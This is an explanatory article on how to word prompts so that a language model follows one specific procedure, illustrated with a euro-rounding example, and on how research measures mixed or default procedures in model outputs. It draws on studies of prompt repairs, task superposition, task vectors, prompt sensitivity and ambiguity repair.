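# How to specify a procedure in a prompt, and how to check that a language model is running it

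## What it means for a prompt to pick out one procedure

Most prompts ask for a result without saying how to reach it. Several methods often fit the wording equally well, and they do not always give the same result. The model may then use different methods on different runs, or switch methods partway through a run. This raises the problems of how to word a prompt so that only one method fits it and how to check whether the model used that method.

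### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers. Changing the model also changes the probabilities. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, warns that even two dated versions within one model family can produce different results, and recommends that applications stay on a fixed version.

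The model first learns these probabilities by training on a very large body of human writing, where its only task is to predict the next token. Later training teaches it to treat a prompt as an instruction and carry it out.

### Function, procedure and execution

Take the prompt "Add up these prices in whole euros", followed by a list of prices. At least three methods fit it:

- **Procedure A** rounds each price to the nearest euro, with halves going up, and then adds.
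- **Procedure B** does the same, except that halves go to the even number, so that 2.50 becomes 2 and 3.50 becomes 4. (The built-in rounding of the programming language Python follows this convention.)
- **Procedure C** adds the exact prices first and rounds the total, with halves going up.

| Prices | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50, 2.50, 1.40 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 6.40, rounded to 6 |
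| 3.50, 1.00, 2.00 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 | 6.50, rounded to 7 |

A *function* is a rule that fixes the output for each input, regardless of the method used to compute it. A, B and C compute three different functions, since each gives a different output for the first list. The second list alone doesn't show whether the functions differ, because different functions can give the same output for a particular input.

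A *procedure*, or algorithm, is a definite sequence of steps that computes a function. Different procedures can compute the same function. For example, one person may round all the prices on a list and then add them, while another rounds each price on reaching it and keeps a running total. They follow different procedures but always get the same total.

*Execution* is running a procedure on one input. Suppose a prompt spells out procedure A and the model answers 6 for the first list. The model may have added first and rounded afterwards, which is procedure C. Using a different procedure from the one in the prompt is a *substitution*. Or the model may have made an *execution slip*, following A but rounding one of the two 2.50s down by mistake, which also gives 6 (3 + 2 + 1). To fix a substitution, the user has to get the model to use the right procedure, whereas fixing a slip means getting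 it to carry out a step more reliably.

The *candidate procedures* for a prompt are those that the prompt allows and the model can carry out. "Add up these prices in whole euros" allows A, B, C and a few others, such as dropping the cents. It leaves at least two decisions unsettled, when to round and what to do with halves. Such decisions are *open choices*, and a model's *default* is what it does about one when the prompt doesn't settle it. A prompt picks out one procedure when it leaves only one candidate. "Round each price to the nearest euro, then add" removes C, and adding "with halves going up" removes B. Which choices a prompt needs to settle depends on its purpose. Hardly anyone needs to fix the order in which the model adds the rounded prices, for example.

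### Ruling out the unwanted continuations

The idea that a prompt should exclude unwanted results as well as invite the wanted one took shape in early work with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) started from the fact that GPT-3 had learned to continue a text as a human writer might. A single person who continues an ambiguous text has one meaning in mind, but they argued that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue it. An ambiguous prompt can therefore get continuations that are inconsistent with each other, as though different people had written them, and the paper likens the model to "a superposition of authors". They advise checking both that the wanted continuation fits the prompt and that the unwanted ones do not.

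Their worked case is a prompt made up of the words "Translate French to English:" and one French sentence, which begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi". The user wants an English sentence next. The most common failure, according to Reynolds and McDonell, is a second French sentence. Nothing in the prompt excludes it: a passage for translation may well run to several sentences, and this one may not have reached its end. They then repair the prompt step by step:

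1. Begin a new line after the French sentence. English becomes likelier, but a passage can also run over several lines.
2. Change the opening to "Translate this French sentence to English". The singular makes a second French sentence less plausible.
3. Put the French in quotation marks. These show where it ends, unless the passage itself contains quoted speech, as a dialogue would.
4. Write "French:" before the sentence and, on the line below, "English:" with nothing after it. Now any sensible continuation is an English translation.

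A second format does the same thing with a very short story, in which a masterful translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". A colon follows the quoted words.

The paper gives no counts for the separate repairs, so their ranking is based on the two researchers' experience with the model. They did test the finished formats on a standard French-English test set, using BLEU scores, which measure how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a reference translation. With Curie, which they believed was the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tested, OpenAI's own prompt format scored 18.7 without solved examples and 27.9 with ten, while the colon format scored 33.3 without any. With Babbage, the smaller version, the colon format scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 for OpenAI's ten-example prompt. The paper's general claim that the colon format does better than the ten-example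 prompt is therefore true for only one of the two models, on a single task.

Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when the model failed under OpenAI's format, it often had not tried to translate at all. It wrote another French sentence, or a row of blanks or underscores. If such failures explain most of the gain from the better prompts, those prompts worked by getting the model to attempt the translation, not by improving its French. This is plausible, but Reynolds and McDonell did not separate these failures from poor translations, so we don't know how much of the gain they explain. The researchers recommended that future benchmarks report scores both with and without such cases.

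All these repairs specify what the model should do but not how. The French sentence ends with the odd phrase "cire de langage", literally "wax of language", and the line "English:" allows a word-for-word translation as readily as a free one. Reynolds and McDonell acknowledge that a prompt of this kind calls up something the model has already learned, without explaining how to do it. To pick out a procedure, a writer has to apply their test to procedures as well as tasks, and check that the prompt fits procedure A but not B or C.

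### What instruction training changed

GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, and some of the difficulty with the French sentence was peculiar to models of that sort. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI added such training. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward in a final round of training. They called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the outputs of its largest version to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples.

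OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced these models, describes the training as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. On this account, the model learns most of its procedures in the first stage, and the second stage affects which of them a prompt brings out. OpenAI's example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same type, about gravity, relativity and the big bang, while InstructGPT gave an explanation. GPT-3 failed here as it did with the French sentence, because a list of similar requests is a good continuation of a request.

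Devices such as the bare "English:" have become much less useful since then. The most similar recent device is the prefilled response, where a developer writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests that end this way, and they follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary.

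Instruction training taught models to guess at the choices a prompt leaves open. Ouyang and colleagues trained towards the user's "inferred" intention, which meant what contractors thought a user wanted, and the contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. Where a request leaves something open, there may have been no single preferred answer to learn. They also found that InstructGPT did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as a request for a list of ten films with both the decade and the setting fixed. The result is old and the model has long since been replaced, but a procedure written out in full is this kind of prompt.

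According to their developers, current models differ in how they handle gaps in a prompt. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 reads prompts literally, particularly at lower effort settings, and does not extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests the user did not make. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. These are developers' descriptions, not measurements. If they are accurate, a user who tells Claude Opus 4.8 how to round one price cannot count on it to round the others the same way. GPT-6 Astra may well treat rounding the prices on a shopping list as routine and choose a method without mentioning it.

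The problem has become harder to notice in one respect. A user can easily spot a French sentence that should be in English, but may miss a total of 6 when they needed 7, because 6 looks plausible.

### When the procedure itself matters

For many requests, specifying a procedure isn't worth the trouble. A user who wants an exact total in cents has no reason to care about the order of the additions, and a programmer whose code passes its tests may not mind how the model wrote it. AI companies' advice has moved in this direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends that users describe the outcome and the criteria for success and let the model choose the path. It warns that older prompts often over-specified the process because earlier models needed more help, and that doing this with GPT-5.5 can narrow the model's search or produce mechanical answers. Anthropic's *The new rules of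 context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming tool, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Both companies make an exception. OpenAI advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters", and Anthropic recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. Neither says much about how to recognise such a case. Anthropic's 80% figure doesn't help either, because coding evaluations usually score the finished code, so a change in procedure that left the code working would not lower the score.

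The clearest case is a calculation that an outside rule prescribes. Suppose an expenses form requires claimants to round each item, with halves rounded up. Procedure A is then correct by definition, and C is wrong even though its total is closer to the true sum. For a hundred items at 2.50 euros each, A gives 300 euros, B gives 200 and C gives 250.

An auditor needs the procedure so that she can recompute each line and compare it with the record. For the prices 3.50, 1.00 and 2.00, a record of procedure A contains the figures 4, 1 and 2, and a record of procedure C contains the subtotal 6.50. Both give a total of 7. If the model supplies only the 7, or a record of the other procedure, she cannot check the work, even though the total is right.

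The procedure also matters when the prompt will be used on inputs unlike any it has been tested on. Suppose a developer tests the euro prompt on fifty price lists in which no price ends in .50. A and B agree on all fifty, but they may give different totals on the first receipt that includes a price of 2.50. The developer could predict the model's total for that receipt if she knew which procedure it was using, but she couldn't predict it from the fifty correct totals alone.

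In all these cases, a prompt may be clear and still not pick out one procedure. Anthropic suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who has little context, because whatever would confuse the colleague will confuse the model too. This is sensible advice, but the test can miss an open choice that confuses nobody. A colleague given the euro prompt will probably round in the usual way and return a total without noticing that there was a decision to make. A better test would be to have two colleagues work separately on a list for which the candidate procedures give different totals, such as 2.50, 2.50, 1.40.

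## How an ambiguous prompt produces mixed behaviour

The euro prompt allows procedures A (round each price, rounding halves up), B (round each price, rounding halves to even) and C (round only the total). On the usual account, each procedure accounts for a share of the model's behaviour, and the prompt's wording affects how large each share is.

### The mixture formula

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, wrote this account as a formula about tasks. With procedures in place of tasks, it becomes:

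P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | procedure, prompt) × P(procedure | prompt)

The bar means "given", and Σ means adding up the products for all the candidate procedures. P(procedure | prompt) is a procedure's share under that prompt. P(output | procedure, prompt) is the probability of an output when the model follows that procedure. For A, B and C, this probability is 1 or 0 if the model makes no mistakes. Xiong and colleagues call the formula an over-simplification of how a language model operates.

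Suppose the euro prompt gives procedure A a share of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2 (invented figures). For the prices 2.50, 2.50 and 1.40, A gives 7, B gives 5 and C gives 6, so 100 runs should produce about 50 sevens, 30 fives and 20 sixes. If the model also mistakenly rounds one of the 2.50s down in one out of ten runs of A, giving 6, the expected counts become 45 sevens, 30 fives and 25 sixes. About five of those sixes come from A, but the answers alone don't show which ones.

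Entropy measures how widely the shares are spread. To calculate it, multiply each share by its logarithm to base 2, add the results and change the sign. For the shares above this gives 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and three equal shares would give 1.58 bits. The entropy falls as the prompt settles more choices:

| Prompt | A | B | C | Entropy |
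|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up these prices in whole euros | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.49 bits |
| The same, plus "Round each price first" | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.95 bits |
| The same, plus "with halves going up" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The second row holds if the extra words remove C and leave A and B in their old ratio of 5 to 3. Real wording could also change that ratio.

These figures are for procedures, and the entropy of the answers can be lower. For the prices 3.50, 1.00 and 2.00, all three procedures give 7, so the answers have an entropy of zero while the procedures still have 1.49 bits. A low entropy of procedures also does not show that the prompt is clear. If the shares under the original prompt were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be only 0.16 bits, although the prompt would still leave both choices open. The model would have a strong default, which might change in another version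 of the model.

### Defaults as a prior

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation for such shares in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from solved examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. One of their prompts has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

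They suggest that each training document has a hidden *concept*, such as the short biography, which makes some continuations more likely than others. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. When it reads a prompt, it in effect averages the predictions of all the concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. This is the mixture formula with concepts in place of procedures.

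Under Bayes' rule, each concept's weight given the prompt, called its *posterior*, is proportional to its *prior*, which is its probability before any evidence, multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept. In the euro example, a prompt that doesn't mention rounding is about equally probable whichever procedure its writer has in mind, so the weights stay close to the prior. On this reading, a model's defaults are its prior. A writer who wanted procedure C would be very unlikely to write "Round each price first", so those words remove nearly all of C's weight.

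Solved examples work in the same way, but their evidence accumulates. If each example is twice as probable under the right concept as under a rival, ten examples multiply the odds in favour of the right concept by about 1,000. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the most probable answer is the one the right concept gives. But prompts don't look like ordinary documents. A biography goes from a name to a nationality and then perhaps to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires the evidence inside each example to outweigh the misleading effect of these jumps.

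They tested the theory on artificial data. Each of five concepts was a hidden Markov model, a statistical process that produces tokens as it moves between unseen states. Small networks trained on about 10 million of these tokens were more accurate when the prompt contained more and longer examples. Extra examples did not help when the training data had only one concept, or when the prompt used concepts that were absent from training. In this setting, a prompt could only select among concepts the network had already learned.

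There are reasons to treat the Bayesian reading as an approximation. If the examples were independent evidence, their order would not matter, but Xie and colleagues found accuracy differences of 10–40% between orderings of the same four examples. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of expert knowledge, reports a more direct challenge in its review of earlier work. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested language models for the martingale property, which means that a reasoner's beliefs do not drift in a predictable direction as more data arrive. A Bayesian learner has this property when the order of the data carries no information, but they found that the models violated it. The review also cites work that found in-context learning consistent with Bayesian learning, so the question was not settled.

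The theory also covers only the first stage of training. Later instruction training rewards the answers that contractors prefer, so a current model's defaults may not match how often people round one way or the other in its training text. The mixture formula can still hold despite these objections, because it requires only that procedures have shares and that the prompt affects them, not that the shares are exact posteriors.

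### Prompts with several tasks at once

Xiong and colleagues tested whether a large model can give several tasks a share at the same time, which, as far as they knew, nobody had studied thoroughly before. Their prompts mixed solved examples from one of four sets of tasks:

- Add two numbers and give the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish.
- Given a country, name its capital, name its continent or write the country's name in capital letters.
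- Given two numbers joined by "@", copy the first, copy the second or add them.
- Given a word, give its first or last letter, in lower or upper case.

Each prompt had 20 examples of every task in its set, in random order, and ended with an unanswered query such as "91 + 83 →". For each set, the researchers ran 100 prompts through GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. They computed the probability that each model gave to each task's correct answer, so they did not have to infer the shares from repeated runs.

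In every set, all three models gave at least two tasks a median probability well above zero, but the probabilities did not match the proportions of examples. In one addition prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, where an exact match would have been 0.25 each. Llama-3 70B favoured sums in digits and Qwen-1.5 72B favoured sums in English. GPT-3.5 had no strong preference in that set but strongly favoured capitals in the country set. These preferences look like defaults that 20 examples of each alternative did not remove. In the letter tasks, all three models gave almost no probability to the two last-letter answers and a good deal to outputs that fitted none of the tasks.

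*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also tested prompts that mixed examples of two simple tasks with examples of a task that combined them. As the number of examples of the combined task rose, more of the output fitted that task and less fitted the simple ones.

A large model's training text may have included lists that mix tasks. To test whether mixed behaviour depends on such lists, Xiong and colleagues trained a small model of the GPT-2 design, with about 86 million parameters, on prompts that each contained a single task. One version learned to return the character at a fixed position in a string of eight, such as the second in one prompt and the sixth in another. A second version learned to add a fixed number from 0 to 9. They then gave these models prompts that mixed two of the tasks. When half the examples returned the second character and half the sixth, the model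 gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. As the mix of examples changed, the output probabilities changed roughly in proportion.

These proportions are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the Bayesian account, although Xiong and colleagues see their findings as support for the account. The small model was trained only on prompts that each contained one task. Suppose it allowed for occasional errors, so that an example of one task was 20 times more likely if that was the task of the whole prompt. With 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other, the surplus of four would give odds of 20⁴, or 160,000 to 1, for the majority task. A model that computed this posterior would give the minority task almost no probability. The observed behaviour is closer to weighting each task by the number of examples that fit it.

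The paper uses a construction of this kind to prove that a seven-layer transformer, the type of network used in all these models, can carry out as many tasks at once as it has attention heads per layer, weighted by the examples in the prompt. The construction checks which task each example fits and averages the results. The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not that training produces one. A separate test used Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and six simple operations on a two-digit number. The larger models generally had more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs, and their probabilities matched the mix of examples more closely.

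Unlike the euro prompt, all these prompts contain evidence for more than one task. When a prompt contains 20 examples each of adding in French and in Spanish, no single task accounts for all of them, and dividing the probability between the two is reasonable. In the euro prompt, every candidate procedure fits all of the text, and the user probably wants only one of them. Xiong and colleagues therefore showed that models can divide their output between tasks when the prompt contains evidence for each, but not that models do so when one task is unclear.

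### What happens after the first token

Xiong and colleagues measured this mixing at the start of the answer. They report that after the first token, the model tends to continue with only one task, and they call this "generation collapse". For example, the answer to 91 + 83 could begin with a digit or with the English word "one". Once the model has written "one", the rest of the English answer is by far the most likely continuation.

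Mixing can therefore mean several things. It can occur within a single next-token distribution. For example, a model that answers the euro prompt with a bare total might give the tokens 7, 5 and 6 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the software draws at random from that distribution, the answers also vary across runs, and a hundred runs will produce about 50 answers of 7, 30 of 5 and 20 of 6. If the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), all hundred answers will be 7, even though the probabilities have not changed.

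Most systems also allow settings in between, through a *temperature* that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which changes the expected counts to about 66, 24 and 10. The shares a user observes therefore depend on the decoding settings as well as the model and the prompt.

If the model writes its steps, it can settle on a procedure as it goes. On the list 2.50, 2.50, 1.40, procedure A gives 3 for the first price and B gives 2. Whichever figure the software draws becomes part of the text, and the formula then applies with the longer text in place of the prompt. If the figure is 3, B is left with almost no probability. But on a list that starts with 3.50, both procedures give 4, so the choice between them stays open until the model reaches a price such as 2.50, where they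 differ.

Finally, a model can mix procedures within one run. It may round the first 2.50 up and the second one down, which again gives 6. This complicates the count of sixes, because a six can come from procedure C, a slip in A, or a switch between A and B, and the mixture formula only describes how often sixes appear.

### Whether "superposition" is more than a metaphor

Xiong and colleagues call their finding "task superposition", and Reynolds and McDonell had earlier described GPT-3 as a superposition of authors. In quantum physics, a superposition is a combination of states whose contributions can cancel each other out. The shares in the mixture formula are ordinary probabilities that add up to 1 and can't cancel, so "mixture" is the more accurate word.

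Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use the term "superposition" in another sense. *Feature superposition* means that a network represents several learned concepts in the same neuron, which can happen even when the prompt is clear. Xiong and colleagues distinguish it from task superposition, which is most apparent in the model's final output.

A more serious objection is that the formula could fit a model that contains nothing corresponding to A, B and C, because any list of probabilities can be split into shares and labelled with procedures. If a single computation gave the answers 7, 5 and 6 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula would fit just as well. To show that the shares are real, researchers have to find something in the network that corresponds to them.

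Xiong and colleagues looked for this in Llama-3 8B, using *task vectors*. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Earlier research had found that part of a middle-layer hidden state encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Inserting that part, the task vector, into a run on a new query can make the model perform the task without any examples. When Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from prompts that mixed tasks, the vectors' positions matched the mix. If a prompt had examples of two tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for those tasks. If it had equal numbers of examples of three tasks, its vector lay near the middle of the three tasks' vectors.

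They also blended two task vectors and inserted the result into the model. The model then gave some probability to the correct answers of both tasks, and these probabilities changed with the blend. But they changed less regularly than with real mixed prompts, and irrelevant outputs received more probability. The paper concludes that blending vectors is enough to produce task superposition but doesn't fully explain it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) found that the contributions of individual examples to a model's representation of the task add up approximately, with the attention mechanism controlling how much each one counts. It offers this as a plausible mechanism for the results of Xiong and colleagues.

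The best evidence that shares can exist inside a network comes from much smaller models. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained transformers from scratch on artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each sequence came from rolling one of three loaded dice, and the network had to infer which die from the rolls. Because the researchers knew each die's odds, they could calculate the exact posterior probability of each die after any number of rolls. In most layers, the hidden state was close to a weighted blend of three task vectors, one for each die, plus a part for the latest roll. The weights closely tracked the posterior. Two other kinds of sequence gave similar results.

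Yan and colleagues then replaced the weights with random ones and checked whether the network's predictions moved to the mixture that the new weights implied. For the dice, a standard measure of the difference between the predictions and that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03. When they matched the weights to the wrong vectors, the predictions did not move as intended. So in these networks, the weights affected the output, and each weight belonged to a particular task.

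The evidence from a full-sized language model in the same paper is weaker. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements in the voice of one persona and compared its hidden state with the vectors for three personas. The weight on the right persona rose from one third to 0.95 as the statements accumulated. They had no exact posterior for comparison, and they did not intervene on those weights.

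They also found that the blending account failed for sequences built around balanced brackets, where the network had to track the whole history of brackets rather than a short summary of it. The account may also fail for a procedure that carries a long record from step to step. And networks trained on many tasks could handle new ones, using directions in the hidden state that had little to do with the blend of familiar task vectors. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) draws a similar contrast between an ideal predictor that considers only the training tasks and one that considers the whole range they came from. So the negative result for unfamiliar concepts in Xie and colleagues' experiment doesn't hold for all networks, and a model's candidate procedures may not form a fixed list.

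The objection therefore fails for small networks on simple data, where researchers can measure and change what the shares correspond to. For large models, the support is partial and comes from tasks with plainly different outputs, such as translating into German or Italian. These experiments did not test procedures that differ in a single step, as A and B do. Whether the network carries out several procedures in parallel is a separate question, which a blend of task vectors does not settle.

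### When a single task is unclear

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of the euro prompt in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023). They gave OpenAI models number sequences that fitted more than one rule. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is to multiply by 4 and add 3, but with another 15 if the rule is to multiply by 3 and combine the result with 3 in binary. The prompt listed the allowed kinds of rule. The researchers asked for the next number in one conversation and for the rule in a separate one.

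The rule a model stated usually produced the next number it gave, with agreement in 67% of cases for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers calculated that picking at random among the valid answers would have given agreement of between about 9% and 15%. Telling the models to choose randomly when several rules fitted made little difference. Disagreements are harder to interpret, because a model may have used two different rules or made a mistake with one.

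These tests used greedy decoding, which hides lower-ranked alternatives. For text-davinci-003, the researchers could also see the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Correct alternative continuations nearly always ranked above every wrong one, and Bartsch and colleagues conclude that the model computes several possible answers and gives significant weight to the ones it doesn't choose. The ranking supports the first part, but the weights were very small. The median log-probability of a correct alternative was about −13.8, which is a probability of about one in a million if the logarithms are natural. In the mixture formula, one rule had nearly the whole share, so a user who sampled from a distribution like that would almost never see the alternative.

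A model's default behaviour, even a strong one, may change with the wording of the prompt. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten fuller ones on each of three classification tasks. The minimal prompts gave no instructions, while the fuller ones named the task and listed the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The study tested three Llama models, each in a base version and an instruction-trained version. It always used greedy decoding, so the variation it reports is between wordings, not between runs of the same prompt.

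For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the fuller prompts raised average accuracy on film reviews from 69% to 85% and reduced the standard deviation across wordings from 7.3 to 4.3 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, they raised average accuracy from 44% to 57% and reduced the standard deviation from 14.4 points to 0.6. But for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, they lowered average accuracy on film reviews from 83% to 78%, and accuracy varied more across wordings.

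The probabilities of the labels help explain the variation. With minimal prompts, the base Llama-3.1-8B gave "positive" and "negative" a combined probability of about 2.5% on film reviews, and with fuller prompts about 53%. Pecher and colleagues call these figures logits, although they had already converted them to probabilities. The accuracy figures above treat whichever label has the higher probability as the model's answer, however small that probability is. When the model wrote freely and the researchers looked for a label in its text, minimal prompts produced the right label only 4% of the time. The model often continued with other text about the film, just as GPT-3 had continued with more French. Much of the trouble, therefore, was that the minimal prompts hadn't made the model likely to classify the review in any way.

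Pecher and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct label from the hidden state at each layer. The probes usually did well in the middle layers with both minimal and fuller prompts. Their accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell towards chance in the last layers, although this pattern was less clear for Llama-2 and for the multiple-choice questions. The researchers conclude that unclear prompts do little harm to the internal processing and cause trouble mainly in the final layers, where the model prepares its output. This is reasonable for a task such as judging a film review. However, the probes were trained to find the correct label, so they show that the information was available, but not whether the model used it or which procedure it was following.

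Instruction training did not remove the sensitivity to wording. With minimal prompts, the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51% on the multiple-choice questions, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points between wordings. With fuller prompts, it averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Adding two solved examples per class to the minimal prompts reduced their standard deviation to 2.4 points. These are small models by current standards, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists prompt sensitivity among the limitations that have persisted through every generation.

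Whether an instruction-trained model mixes procedures or settles on a default seems to depend on the prompt. GPT-3.5 divided its probability between tasks when the prompt gave examples of each. In the number sequences, where a single task was ambiguous, OpenAI's models mostly kept to one rule. None of these studies ran a single ambiguous prompt many times on a 2026 model and counted the procedures, so how often current models use each one remains uncertain. If strong defaults are typical, a user could run the euro prompt a hundred times, get 7 every time and conclude that the prompt was clear, even though a slightly different wording might give 5 just as reliably.

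## Finding the choices a prompt leaves open

A model's strong default can hide a choice that the prompt leaves open, so the user has to start by listing the decisions the procedure needs. The user can then sample many answers, group them by behavior, and ask the model how it reads the prompt. The last step is to decide which choices are worth settling.

### Listing the decisions

A practical way to make the list is to work through the procedure by hand on an awkward input and note each point where two careful people might do different things. For the euro prompt, this could be a receipt with a refund, a missing price and a printed subtotal:

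| Kind of decision | In the euro prompt |
|---|---|
| Order of steps | Does the model round each price, or only the total? |
| Rounding | Does it round to the nearest euro or drop the cents? |
| Ties | Does 2.50 become 2 or 3? |
| Missing data | Does an item without a price count as 0, or should the model report it? |
| Stopping rule | At a printed subtotal, does the model stop, skip it or add it in? |
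| Edge cases | Does a refund of −2.50 become −2 or −3? |

The fuller prompt, "Round each price to the nearest euro, with halves going up, then add", settles the first three decisions but not the others. Even "up" is unclear for the refund, since it could mean towards the larger number (−2) or away from zero (−3).

Leaving a decision out of a prompt seems to cause more trouble than wording it clumsily. In *Substance Beats Style* (2025), Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues studied 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students saw a few test cases for a Python function and described the function in words. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 then wrote code from the description. If the code failed a test, the students could revise the description and try again.

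One task was to compute a grocery bill with sales tax. A student's first description covered the multiplication, the sum and the tax, but the code failed. In one test it returned 15.4401 instead of 15.44. The student added that the model should shorten a longer result to two decimal places, and the new code passed. "Shorten" could still mean rounding or cutting off the extra digits, and all three published tests give the same results either way.

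For each task, experienced teachers listed the *clues*, the pieces of information that describe what the function should do. Students' final prompts succeeded 90% of the time when they contained every clue and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. With GPT-4o in place of the older model, the figures were 86% and 46%.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers replaced technical terms with others that students use, such as "integer" with "whole number". They made 65 such substitutions and measured the results with three newer models. Replacing an unconventional term with the standard one never produced a reliable gain. Some replacements of a standard term made the results worse, including "list" with "set" and "return" with "print". But in Python a set is a different data type from a list, and printing a value is different from returning it, so these swaps also changed what the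 prompt asked for.

The result about clues is a correlation, and the teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so some association was likely from the start. But the students' revisions also support the result. Students whose edits led back to a failure they had already seen eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Two thirds of the edits in these loops only reworded or adjusted clues that were already in the prompt.

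### Sampling answers and grouping them

Sampling can reveal decisions that the list missed. It is easiest when the answers are programs, because software can run them all on the same inputs and compare the results. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, built a tool called SpecFix on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 20 programs from one description.
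2. The model also writes test inputs, and SpecFix runs every program on them. Programs that give the same outputs throughout form one group, or *semantic cluster*.
3. SpecFix computes the entropy of the groups' shares. It also checks how many of the worked examples in the description the programs satisfy.
4. If any group satisfies all the examples, SpecFix selects the largest such group. If none does, the model corrects a program from the largest group until it satisfies them.
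5. The model sees the selected and rejected programs with their outputs, and makes a small change to the description so that only the selected behaviour fits.

SpecFix repeats this up to three times. The groups correspond to functions, not procedures. Even programs for different functions, such as A and B, share a group unless their outputs differ on at least one test input.

One description asked for a program to swap the case of all letters and replace all vowels. In 10% of samples, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a program that swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels, which matched the examples in the description. In the other 90%, the program swapped the case of only the consonants. SpecFix inserted the word "Additionally" to show that the second operation follows the first, and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a correct program every time.

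Another description called for removing "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean removing every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy of each. All 20 programs kept the first copy, so the entropy was zero, and only an example in the description showed that this was wrong. SpecFix changed the description to read "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input".

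Sampling alone could not have settled either case, because the majority was wrong both times. The overall results are consistent with this. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, SpecFix rewrote about 40% of the descriptions for GPT-4o and raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 82.0% to 87.6%, a relative gain of 6.8%. Targeting only lower entropy gave a relative gain of 0.9%, and targeting only the examples gave 4.2%. A user without examples has to supply the same information by looking at one answer from each group and saying which is right.

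The rewritten descriptions often, but not always, helped other models. GPT-4o's rewrites for HumanEval+ raised Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate on the same problems from 68% to 74%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 73% to 71%.

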